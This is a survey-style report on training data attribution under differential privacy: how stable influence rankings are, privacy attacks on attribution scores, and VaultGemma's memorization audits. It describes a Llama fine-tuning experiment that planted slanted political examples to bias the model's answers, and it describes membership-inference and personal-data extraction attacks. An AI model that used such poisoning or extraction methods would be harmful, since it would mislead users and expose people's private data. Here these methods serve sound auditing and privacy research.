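The closest study to the missing comparison is older and uses smaller models. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two handwritten digits or two handwritten letters, using about 1,000 and 800 examples respectively. They compared the top tenth of each ranking across pairs of runs, where the overlap expected by chance is 10 percent. When only the starting parameters differed, TracIn's overlap was 56 percent for the digits and 63 percent for the letters. When only the order of the data differed, it was 79 and 70 percent.

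Those tasks are much easier than CIFAR-10, and agreement on the top tenth of a ranking is much easier to reach than agreement on the top 0.2 percent. The numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that two CIFAR-10 models trained without noise from different starting parameters might well share no more than half of their top 100 images.

Leave-one-out retraining did even worse. Its overlap across starting parameters was 19 percent for the digits and 12 percent for the letters, barely better than chance, so approximating it more accurately would not solve the problem.

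Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the effect of the seed. They trained networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 runs for each half. For the typical test image, the variance caused by the seed was 3.43 times the variance caused by the choice of half. Swapping one random half of the data for another thus mattered less than changing the seed, and swapping a single image must matter far less still.

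Averaging over n runs divides the variance due to the seed by n, so reducing it to a tenth of the variance due to the data would take about 35 runs per half. Two language models were much steadier, with ratios of 0.19 and 0.39, possibly because both started from pretrained parameters rather than from scratch.

The order of the training data can change an example's influence score even when almost everything else stays the same. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two examples of the digit 1. The same example received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Over many shuffles, influence functions, TracIn and a third standard method each selected noticeably different sets of examples from one shuffle to the next.

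Part of this problem comes from how researchers compute TracIn. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the original version scores an example using only the training steps that included it, so two identical copies almost always get different scores. The checkpoint version described earlier gives identical copies the same score within a run, but that score still depends on which checkpoints the run passed through.

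Rankings that differ between training runs may each be correct for their own run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and scored blocks of training text over short stretches of training. In four such stretches, the scores predicted the results of retraining from the same checkpoint well (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99). But when runs used different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, their rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09. A block could therefore have a real effect in one run and a different effect in the next.

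An auditor investigating one deployed model wants to know what happened in the training run that produced it, and a ranking from that run may be accurate. An auditor who wants to remove examples and retrain needs scores that also hold for the next run.

### Influence as a statistical test

Panda and colleagues deal with this instability by including the randomness in their definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly defines influence as a change in the whole range of models that training might produce.

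Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to include a certain example in a model's training data. An auditor sees only the model's loss on a test case and has to guess whether the example was included. If the auditor can do no better than chance, the example's effect on that loss can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between training runs. The more reliably the auditor can guess, the more influence the example has on that test case.

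The auditor can raise a false alarm by guessing that the example is missing when it was present, or miss a removal by failing to notice it. A cautious auditor will raise fewer false alarms but miss more removals. The trade-off curve shows the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate. If the example has no influence, an auditor who accepts 5 percent false alarms will miss 95 percent of removals.

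Averaging would lose some of the information in this curve. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing the second raises it by 1 percent in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain is the same, but a developer who can retrain only once should remove the first example, and one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

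Because curves are awkward to rank, Panda and colleagues reduce each one to a single number, μ. They prove that when training consists of many small, similar steps, the trade-off curve approaches a standard shape. It is the curve for telling apart two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1 and whose centers are μ apart:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here α is the false alarm rate, β is the miss rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The example has no influence when μ = 0, and otherwise the sign of μ gives the direction of its influence. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, an auditor would detect 26 percent of removals when μ = 1 and 64 percent when μ = 2.

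Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the example. f-INE, the method Panda and colleagues propose, estimates it from a single run. At each checkpoint, it measures how similar the test case's gradient is to the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, and to those of a batch that leaves it out. It uses these two sets of similarities in place of the losses from training runs with and without the example.

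To test f-INE on a language model, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a clean set of instructions and responses to which they had added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Negative answers rose by 40 percent for Biden and 60 percent for abortion compared with a model trained on the clean data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 percent of the Biden examples, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models, and an expected 20 percent for a random ranking. Over the full dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64 percent less across three training runs.

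One planted example, a short story about Biden's childhood with a faintly cynical ending, shows where the improvement came from. LESS scored it only 0.04 because LESS averages over checkpoints, and the averages with and without the example were nearly the same. But at some checkpoints the similarities were much higher than any in the comparison set. f-INE compares the full distributions, so it scored the story 2.64 and ranked it in the top tenth.

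These scores don't show that deleting one planted example would have changed the model, since 49 similar ones would have remained. f-INE measures influence at individual training steps, and its theory gives only an upper limit on influence over the whole run.

### What the privacy guarantee caps

The coin-toss game is essentially the test that privacy auditors use, so the limit that DP places on their error rates applies here too:

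$$1-\beta \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$$

At ε = 1 and negligible δ, an auditor with a 5 percent false alarm rate can detect at most 14 percent of removals of a record from the training data. This limit holds for every record and every test case, even if the auditor has all the checkpoints.

The inequality is too loose to be useful at larger values of ε, but Panda and colleagues took their definition from a version of DP that caps μ directly. If we treat DP-SGD's guarantee as approximately of this kind, with δ = 0.00001, μ is at most about 0.9 at ε = 4 and about 1.5 at ε = 7. An auditor with a 5 percent false alarm rate could then detect at most about 24 percent of removals at ε = 4 and about 44 percent at ε = 7. At ε = 68 there is practically no cap.

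The cap is a worst-case bound that has to hold for every possible dataset, including one in which a single strange record has as much effect as the clipping threshold allows. Influence, however, concerns a particular record in a particular dataset. *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh et al., 2023) similarly notes that a DP bound does not measure the leakage risk to specific records. A small epsilon therefore guarantees that every record has little influence, but every record may also have little influence when epsilon is large.

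In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), Yu, Kamath and colleagues calculated a separate epsilon for each training example from the size of its gradients during the run, and found that most were much smaller than the official one. Examples with a high training loss had larger values, and on CIFAR-10 the class the model recognized worst had an average epsilon 44.2 percent higher than the class it recognized best. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) also found that correctly classified examples are better protected on average. Difficult and unusual examples are therefore the most likely to leave a trace that auditors can detect after DP training.

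### Did the method fail, or did single images stop mattering?

The overlap results could mean either that noisy checkpoints prevented TracIn from finding training images that strongly affected the DP models, or that no single image had much effect and there was little to find.

At ε = 4 and ε = 7, the guarantee supports the second reading because it limits how much any one image could have influenced the model. There is also direct evidence that DP-SGD weakens the influence of rare examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that accurate models must memorize some unusual training examples, because each may be the only support for the correct answer on a similar test case. It attributes the lower accuracy of DP models to their inability to memorize such examples. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie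 and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect mathematically for a two-layer network. In ordinary training, the parameters gradually align with the unusual details of individual examples. In DP training, clipping makes each step of this alignment smaller, and noise disturbs it. In the paper's experiments, including some on CIFAR-10, DP models made more errors on unusual images.

If the noise-free model's prediction for a test image depended on one rare training image, DP training may have removed that dependence. The two lists should then differ, with the rare image ranked lower for the DP model.

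But TracIn cannot show on its own that no image mattered. It returns a top 100 for any model, even if all 100 images had a negligible effect. It also typically uses an example's full gradient, while DP-SGD trained on the clipped one, so its scores can include influence that clipping prevented. An auditor who treats the list as causes could blame images that made no difference. A μ close to zero from f-INE would be a clearer sign of negligible influence, but Panda and colleagues did not try f-INE on a model trained with DP.

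The first reading has less support. The top 100 images overlapped far more than expected by chance, so the noisy checkpoints still held information about which images resembled the test case in ways the model used. The mislabeling result adds little, because a model can pass that test without any single image having influenced it. The second reading cannot explain the results at ε = 68, where the guarantee allows individual images almost unlimited influence. Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the disagreement at all three noise levels.

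A larger version of the experiment, with several noise-free runs and several DP runs with different seeds, could separate these explanations. If the rankings from the noise-free runs agreed with one another much better than those from the DP runs did, DP would be making the rankings less reliable. If the DP rankings agreed with one another but not with the noise-free ones, DP would have changed which images matter. The researchers would then have to remove the top-ranked images, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing random images. Given the variation that Vary and colleagues measured, each comparison would take dozens of runs.

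Until someone does this, auditors can rely more on findings about kinds of examples than on findings about individual ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the types of text with the most and least influence were largely the same across seeds. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, rankings of single blocks did not hold in other runs, but worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were overrepresented at both ends of the ranking in every run. When they deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random text. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so some of that drop may have come from losing examples of the format rather than of the arithmetic.

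## Why noise added to attribution scores hides what auditors look for

DP-SGD adds noise during training. A developer can instead train an ordinary model and add noise to the attribution scores before showing them to an outsider. The model then keeps its full accuracy, and each training record still has its full effect on the model. But the noise needed to hide one record's effect is usually larger than most of the scores, so the outsider learns little about which records mattered.

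### What scores and explanations reveal

Training data leaks most clearly when a system explains a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested such explanations on simple models trained on 2,000 hospital records. An attacker who has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training set submits it to the model and asks for an explanation. A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record, so it can appear in its own explanation, which reveals that it was in the training set.

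The attack identified 63 percent of the training records when the explanation listed the five most influential records, and 33 percent when it listed only one. The attack produces no false alarms because the explanation shows only real training records.

Unusual records were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2 percent of the hospital data, and the five-record explanations revealed all of them. In a set of dog and fish photographs, one-record explanations revealed 64 percent of the few pictures with birds in them, compared with 16 percent of all pictures. Shokri and colleagues collected 1,790 of the 1,800 training images by choosing their queries carefully. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) concludes that the records most at risk are those that strongly shape the model and that the model still fits poorly, which are often the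 records auditors are looking for.

Attribution scores can reveal whether a record is in a dataset, even if nobody sees the records themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, consider a marketplace that pays patients according to how much their medical data improves a model. An attacker submits a copy of someone else's record and requests its score. If the original is already in the dataset, the copy adds little and gets a lower score. To learn what counts as low, the attacker first computes scores on similar datasets with and without the record.

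Wang and colleagues measured this attack by the chance that it ranks a random member of the dataset above a random non-member, where guessing gives 0.5. Their best result was 0.765, and many others were only slightly above 0.5. They present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that better attacks are possible.

A feature explanation shows which parts of an image affected a model's prediction. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) used such explanations to identify about 21 percent of the training images in a set of food photographs, while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of other images. Fine-tuning the models with DP reduced the attack's success almost to that of guessing. This protection works because a feature explanation, unlike a list of attribution scores, is computed from the model and the input alone, without the training data.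 *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, describes explanations by example as easy to understand but a breach of privacy when the examples are real data points.

Fu and colleagues distinguish two ways of releasing attribution scores. In central release, an analyst receives scores for the whole training set, so the privacy guarantee has to protect every record in it. In per-record release, each data owner learns only the score of their own record. Owners already know their own records, so the guarantee only has to protect everyone else's. An outside auditor looking for the cause of a bad answer normally needs central release, which is much harder to protect.

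### Why influence scores need so much noise

DP noise has to be in proportion to the sensitivity, and for influence functions the inverse Hessian makes the sensitivity very large. One can split the Hessian into separate directions, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the parts of the test gradient and the training gradient that lie along direction *i*, and $\mu_i$ is the eigenvalue, the influence score becomes a simple sum:

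$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\sum_i \frac{a_i\, b_i}{\mu_i}$$

If the product of the two gradient parts is 0.01, it adds 0.01 to the size of the score in a direction with curvature 1, but 10 in a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001. A record whose gradient points along a flat direction can therefore get a very large score.

Neural networks have many flat directions. Fu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that most of the eigenvalues were between −0.01 and 0.01. They computed the influence of 100 training examples on one test image. Most scores were close to zero, some around 0.00001, but a few were around 10. The few extreme scores determine the sensitivity, while most of the ranking depends on small differences among the rest.

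Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, so each direction contributes $a_i b_i/(\mu_i + \lambda)$. If no eigenvalue is negative, the inverse can multiply a gradient by at most 1/λ, which is 10 to 1,000 for typical values of λ (0.1 to 0.001). Noise in proportion to that limit would still swamp most scores. A much larger λ would lower the limit, but it would also hide the differences in curvature until the score measured little more than how well the two gradients align.

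Negative eigenvalues can remove even the 1/λ limit. With λ = 0.01 and an eigenvalue of −0.0099, the sum is 0.0001 and the multiplier is 10,000. Damping gives a bound only if λ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, so that the damped matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are above zero). Developers usually choose a λ that gives useful scores on their data, and Fu and colleagues point out that this is rarely the value DP would require. Replacing the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues restores the limit, but it remains loose.

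The gradients have no fixed maximum, so the developer also has to clip something, such as the scores. Suppose a developer has scored 1,000 training records for one harmful answer, with a high score meaning that the record made the answer more likely. Nearly all the scores are between 0 and 0.1, but record D scores 2 and record E scores 10. The developer lowers every score above a chosen limit to that limit, then adds Laplace noise. If changing a record affects only its own score, which is a generous assumption, the sensitivity equals the limit, and so does the noise scale at ε = 1.

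| Record | Exact score | Clipped at 0.1 | Clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| D | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Noise scale at ε = 1 | | 0.1 | 10 |

With the tight limit, D and E look the same and barely exceed C, although E had 125 times as much influence as C. The noise is larger than the scores of A, B and C. With the loose limit, E keeps its score, but noise of scale 10 could easily turn B's score of 0.03 into −7 or 12.

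Even E, the most influential record, is hard to find in the noisy list. Each ordinary record has about a 28 percent chance of ranking above it, so on average about 275 of the 1,000 records would do so. Changing the limit doesn't help, because the noise grows with it. At ε = 1, no record's score before noise is added can exceed zero by more than one noise scale.

At ε = 10, the noise would be a tenth as large, and E would usually come first. But the guarantee would allow one record to make an outcome about 22,000 times as likely. Noise small enough for the auditor to identify E would also let anyone else who sees the list identify it.

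Real attribution scores are hard to protect because changing one record alters the trained parameters and the Hessian, and therefore every other record's score. Fu and colleagues estimated that the sensitivity of clipped influence scores was larger than the average score, even with tight clipping. DP-SGD adds noise to a sum of many gradients, which makes the noise relatively small, but attribution requires a separate noisy score for every record.

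### Data Shapley

Data Shapley doesn't use the Hessian, but its scores are also very sensitive to individual records. It measures how much an example contributes on average when it joins different subsets of the training data. One way to compute it is to put the records in a random order, add them one at a time, and retrain after each addition. The score of record *j* is the average change in performance when it joins, over all possible orders σ:

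$$v_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[U(S_j^{\sigma}\cup\{z_j\}) - U(S_j^{\sigma})\right]$$

Here $S_j^{\sigma}$ is the set of records that come before *j* in the order, and *U* is the performance of a model trained on a given set, usually its accuracy.

Suppose a model is right 50 percent of the time when its training data has no example of a rare disease and 90 percent of the time when it has at least one. A single example always adds 40 points, so its score is 40. If a second patient contributes an identical record, whichever record comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing, so each scores 20 when averaged over both orders. Deleting one patient's record would then raise the other's score from 20 to 40, a change as large as the original score.

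Much of the difficulty comes from small subsets of the training data. A network trained on a handful of examples may improve a lot when it gets one more, or get worse if that example is mislabeled. The average in the formula can hide these jumps, but the noise added for differential privacy (DP) has to be enough to mask the largest effect a record could have.

To measure the effect in practice, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and estimated Data Shapley scores in several ways. They flipped one training label, recomputed the scores, and divided the largest change by the average size of a score. They did not search for the worst possible change, so they treat the result as a lower-bound estimate of the true ratio.

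The ratio was above 100 for naive sampling, which picks subsets at random. Some of that may be chance variation between samples, because naive sampling gives poor estimates. The ratio was 4.6 for permutation sampling, which uses the random orders described above, and 4.7 for a version that stops early once adding more records makes little difference. Choosing a subset size first and then a subset of that size gave 4.9. The best variant used subsets of one fixed size and had a ratio of 1.009.

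At ε = 1, these ratios roughly equal the noise scale divided by the average score. Permutation sampling would need noise more than four times as large as the average score. Even the best variant would need noise about as large as the score, and it no longer averages over subsets of all sizes, which the Shapley value requires.

Clipping each change in performance limits the effect of any one step, but each record is used in many steps. In a random order, a record comes before any other given record half the time, so it can affect about half of the terms in every other record's score. The developer could limit how often each record is used, but that leaves fewer subsets for estimating the other scores. Fu and colleagues report that an existing differentially private method of this kind performs only about as well as naive sampling.

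### Scoring many records

The noise described so far is for a single release, but an audit needs many. Every score depends on the whole dataset, so each release reveals a little more about every record. Under the simplest DP rule, the epsilons add up, so releasing 1,000 scores with ε = 0.1 each gives a total of 100. Tighter accounting reduces the total to about 20 at δ = 0.00001, which still allows one record to make an outcome hundreds of millions of times as likely.

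A developer could instead fix the total ε at 1 and divide it evenly among the 1,000 scores. Under the simple rule, each score would then get ε = 0.001 and need 1,000 times as much noise as a single score released at ε = 1. The problem gets worse with more bad answers, because influence scores are specific to one test case and each new case needs a new list. Fu and colleagues know of no efficient method for protecting scores for an entire training set at once.

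### Ways around the problem

One option is to accept a larger epsilon and rely on known attacks being weaker than the worst case. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied scores that rank public images by how useful they are for a task represented by 1,000 private images. It tested attacks on scores based on image similarity and on scores from TRAK, an attribution method that compares compressed gradients. When no noise was added and 1 percent of non-members were wrongly flagged, the attacks identified 98.4 percent of the private images from the similarity scores and all of them from the TRAK scores.

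At ε = 100, these figures fell to 5.4 and 33.2 percent. At ε = 10, they were 1.1 and 1.7 percent, close to the 1 percent expected from guessing. A weak formal guarantee can therefore stop the attacks tried so far, but someone may find a better attack after the scores are public. Wahdany and colleagues leave to future work a thorough study of how much the noise harms the scores.

A second option, per-record release, gives each patient only the score of their own record. The patient can see whether the record mattered, and the developer only has to hide the other patients' data. But an auditor with no record in the data receives no scores. Even a patient who receives a score of 0.08 cannot tell whether it is high without seeing other scores, and patients who pool their scores to compare them may undo the protection if each score was protected separately.

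Wang and colleagues avoid this weakness by changing what the score measures. They start from a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the *K* most similar training examples. Its Shapley values are easy to compute exactly but hard to protect, because with ten classes, one record can change another's score by at least 0.45 in the worst case, while many scores in a dataset of 10,000 records are around 0.0001.

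The threshold version lets every training example within a fixed distance vote, instead of only the *K* nearest. Whether a record gets a vote therefore doesn't depend on the others, whereas in the usual method a new record can push another out of the *K* nearest. A record's score then depends on the rest of the data only through three counts: the size of the dataset, the number of neighbors within the distance, and the number of those neighbors with the correct label.

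Adding or removing one record changes each count by at most 1. At ε = 1, the counts for one test case each need fewer than ten units of noise, which hardly matters when there are hundreds of neighbors. The server adds noise once and computes every owner's score from the same noisy counts, so owners who compare scores learn nothing about anyone outside their group beyond what those counts reveal.

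Wang and colleagues tested the method by giving 10 percent of the records wrong labels and measuring how well low scores identified them. On one dataset at ε = 0.1, the method had a 0.883 chance of ranking a random mislabeled record as more suspicious than a random correct one, compared with 0.919 without noise. Adding noise directly to an older nearest-neighbor score gave 0.49, no better than guessing. A slower version that computed this older score on random samples of the data reached 0.733.

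The method has two main limits for an auditor. First, it explains a nearest-neighbor classifier, usually one that works on embeddings from a public model, not the network that misbehaved. It may therefore find a mislabeled scan without showing that the scan caused the network's mistake. Second, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover giving an outsider the full list of scores, because each score uses that record's own label. The outsider could safely receive the noisy counts and use them to score records they already hold. The server that produces the counts still sees all the raw data, so the data owners have to trust it.

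DP works well on scores averaged over groups of records, as it does on other averages. Suppose the developer from the earlier example clips every score at 0.1 and publishes only the mean for each vendor, with 1,000 records per vendor. If a record affects only its own score, it can change the mean by at most 0.0001, and noise of that scale gives ε = 1. A careless vendor with a mean of 0.06 would still stand out from others with a mean of 0.03. In practice, a record would also affect other scores, which would increase the sensitivity, so the developer would have to limit that effect too.

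However, the group score would not reveal record E. Clipping cuts its score from 10 to 0.1, so the record raises the vendor's mean by only about 0.00007, which is less than the noise scale. Group scores are therefore useful for finding faults throughout a source, but not for finding a single record that caused one bad answer. Because group privacy has limits, the noise also fails to hide a person's data if all 1,000 records come from that person.

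The last option is to give exact scores to an auditor who has a legal duty to keep them secret. This loses no accuracy, and the auditor can open the top-ranked records, check their labels and ask for the model to be retrained without them. But it replaces a mathematical guarantee with trust in the auditor's conduct and security. Stolen scores would expose the same people as published ones, and the people in the data cannot check that the auditor has kept the scores secret.

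Confidential access also leaves open what the auditor may publish. A report that traces a harmful answer to one patient's record could reveal that the patient was in the dataset. The auditor could publish a finding about a whole vendor with much less risk, and could add DP noise to any totals. Readers would still have to take the evidence about individual records on trust, unless a second auditor repeats the work under the same duty of secrecy.

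The auditor may also need to keep its test cases secret. The developer needs them or their gradients to compute influence scores, and could learn from them which faults the auditor is looking for. Hiding the test cases and sharing only the scores may not protect them, because the private images that Wahdany and colleagues identified played the same role as an auditor's test cases. Fu and colleagues suggest combining DP with secure computation so that the two sides could compare gradients without showing them to each other, but they list this as an open problem.

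## VaultGemma: what can be traced in a language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) covers all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers more often apply DP only to fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a pretrained model to a task, and this leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

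When Google released VaultGemma, it called the model the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy (DP), and no larger DP-pretrained language model, open or closed, seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Amer Sinha still used VaultGemma to show that DP works at production scale.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the training run. Google used the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as for its Gemma 2 models, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The run had 100,000 steps. Each step clipped the gradients of about 518,000 sequences and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping threshold. Training used each sequence about four times on average.

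In a training step that uses a given sequence, the sequence can shift the parameters more than the noise does in the same direction. The privacy guarantee therefore also depends on random sampling, because someone studying the model doesn't know which few of the 100,000 steps used the sequence. An auditor with a log of the batches would know, and could learn more about single sequences than an epsilon of 2 suggests.

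### The cost in capability

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that large models can still learn when the noise in each update outweighs the gradient. However, the noise reduces how much these models learn. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

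| Test (score in percent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which depends on remembering particular facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found a similar weakness in longer texts. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article, had it write the article, and checked its claims against the original. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but was trained on the same data mixture,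 reached 50.3 percent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, about the same as VaultGemma, although it was trained before the articles were written.

These errors make auditing harder. In fine-tuning experiments with another model, Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spread predictions over more possible words, which may make false statements more likely. If VaultGemma makes a false statement because it never learned the true fact, there is no false document to find, but an attribution method would still return a list of training examples.

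### What one sequence can do

The privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences, which rarely correspond to people or documents. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together into one. A 10,000-token report therefore takes up about ten sequences, and a person's details may appear in hundreds of them. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, though most sources contributed a document fewer than three times. Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

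In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They add that user-level protection would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users.

The guarantee can be worked through for a particular fault. Suppose that without a certain sequence, 1 in 100 training runs would produce a model that recommends a dangerous dose of some drug. Let $p_0$ be that probability and $p_k$ the probability when the data includes *k* copies of the sequence. Applying the DP inequality once for each copy gives

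$$p_k \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0 + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

Delta is so small that the second term hardly matters for the first few copies. The first term grows by a factor of 7.4 with each copy.

| Copies | Limit if the fault had a 1 percent chance | Limit if it had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.005% |
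| 3 | None | 0.04% |
| 6 | None | 16% |
| 7 | None | None |

With three copies, the formula gives a limit of 403 percent, which rules nothing out. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome, a model without the fault, lowers the limit to 99.8 percent, which is still too high to be useful. If the fault is rarer, it takes more copies to make the limit this weak. For a document that appears seven times in the mixture, the guarantee allows the probability of a fault to rise from one in a million to near certainty.

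These figures are upper limits and do not predict what three copies would do, since most sequences have far less effect than the worst case. Epsilon and delta also summarize a more detailed privacy calculation, and the summary understates the protection. If the full guarantee has roughly the bell-curve shape used earlier for influence, with μ at about 0.33, then one, two and three copies could raise a 1 percent chance to at most about 2, 5 and 9 percent. These are rough estimates that Google does not guarantee.

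### Two tests of memorization

Sinha and colleagues at Google tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. They took about a million training samples spread evenly across the data sources, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which at most 10 percent of the text differed. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable share of its training data.

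In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argued in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test had missed the text most likely to be memorized. A random sample of a huge collection is mostly passages that occur once, and language models almost never memorize those, with or without DP. The guarantee is weakest for passages that occur many times.

Diwan and colleagues therefore deliberately chose such passages. They started with 15,000 from an existing benchmark drawn from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Each 100-token passage occurs at least five times in the Pile. Its first half always has the same continuation there, and its second half is neither a repeated phrase nor copied from the first. After the researchers converted the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 remained. They gave the models the first half of each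 passage and took the most likely continuation.

| Model | Exact matches | At most 10 percent different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages word for word, 30 percent fewer than Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers gave each model five attempts with some randomness, the rates of word-for-word reproduction rose to 9.8 percent for VaultGemma and 13.6 percent for Gemma 2 2B. Part of the difference may come from size, since larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is similar in size to VaultGemma but was trained on different data. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of how much DP reduced memorization of frequent text.

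Some of the text VaultGemma reproduced was harmless. One passage was the template code that Apple's software puts into new iPhone apps, which a good programming assistant should be able to complete. Another was the second half of a SHA-384 hash, a random-looking string of 64 characters that web pages use to verify a downloaded script. The hash is better evidence of memorization, because a model that had never seen it would have practically no chance of producing half of it correctly.

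The privacy guarantee also indicates roughly how common the hash was in the training data. If ten training sequences had contained it, the formula above would allow the model at most a 0.8 percent chance of reciting it, nearly all of which comes from the accumulated delta, so the hash was probably in more than ten. If Google implemented DP-SGD correctly, an auditor can apply the same reasoning to any distinctive text the model reproduces, without seeing the training data.

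Both test results are compatible with the guarantee but hard to reconcile with each other. If only 1 in 10,000 of Google's samples had been as easy to extract as the benchmark passages, Google's test should have found about eight exact matches. Perhaps such passages are rarer than that in the Gemma mixture, which Google had filtered partly to reduce recitation. The benchmark also favors text that a model can recite, so the 7.6 percent result is weak evidence about frequent text in general.

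In a second attack, Diwan and colleagues tried to extract personal data from VaultGemma. They gave it 200 prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", filled in with common first names, and searched the web for the details it produced. In two cases the details matched a real person. One answer included a council employee's full name, employer and working email address.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the 1 percent rate is hard to interpret. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and repeating a prompt would have given the same answer because the model always gave its most likely continuation. Diwan and colleagues also say they cannot confirm whether the details were in the training data.

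### How many copies it takes

No one outside Google knows how often the recited passages occurred in VaultGemma's data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) avoided this problem in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* by fine-tuning four small models, including VaultGemma, on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that they inserted between 1 and 50 times each. They then gave each model the text before an address or number and asked for the rest.

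After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B revealed 88 percent of the values that had appeared ten times, and VaultGemma revealed 46 percent of those that had appeared 50 times. VaultGemma was the most resistant of the four models, but Google's guarantee covers only the pretraining data. A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records without differential privacy gets no guarantee for those records.

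When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned with DP at ε = 5, none of the models revealed any value, even those with 50 copies. The group epsilon for 50 copies is 250, so the guarantee would have allowed the models to reveal all of those values. This is the clearest evidence that the group limit is a poor prediction of what a model reveals. With clipping but no noise, Llama 3.2 1B recited every value that had appeared 50 times.

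The attacks recovered no secrets from VaultGemma, possibly because it had hardly learned anything. Its accuracy on a task with three possible answers fell from 54 to 32 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The attacks also recovered none from Gemma 2 2B, which still scored 74 percent on that task, down from 87, so poor learning probably doesn't explain both results. However, the attacks were fairly simple, and Noor and colleagues warn that stronger ones might succeed.

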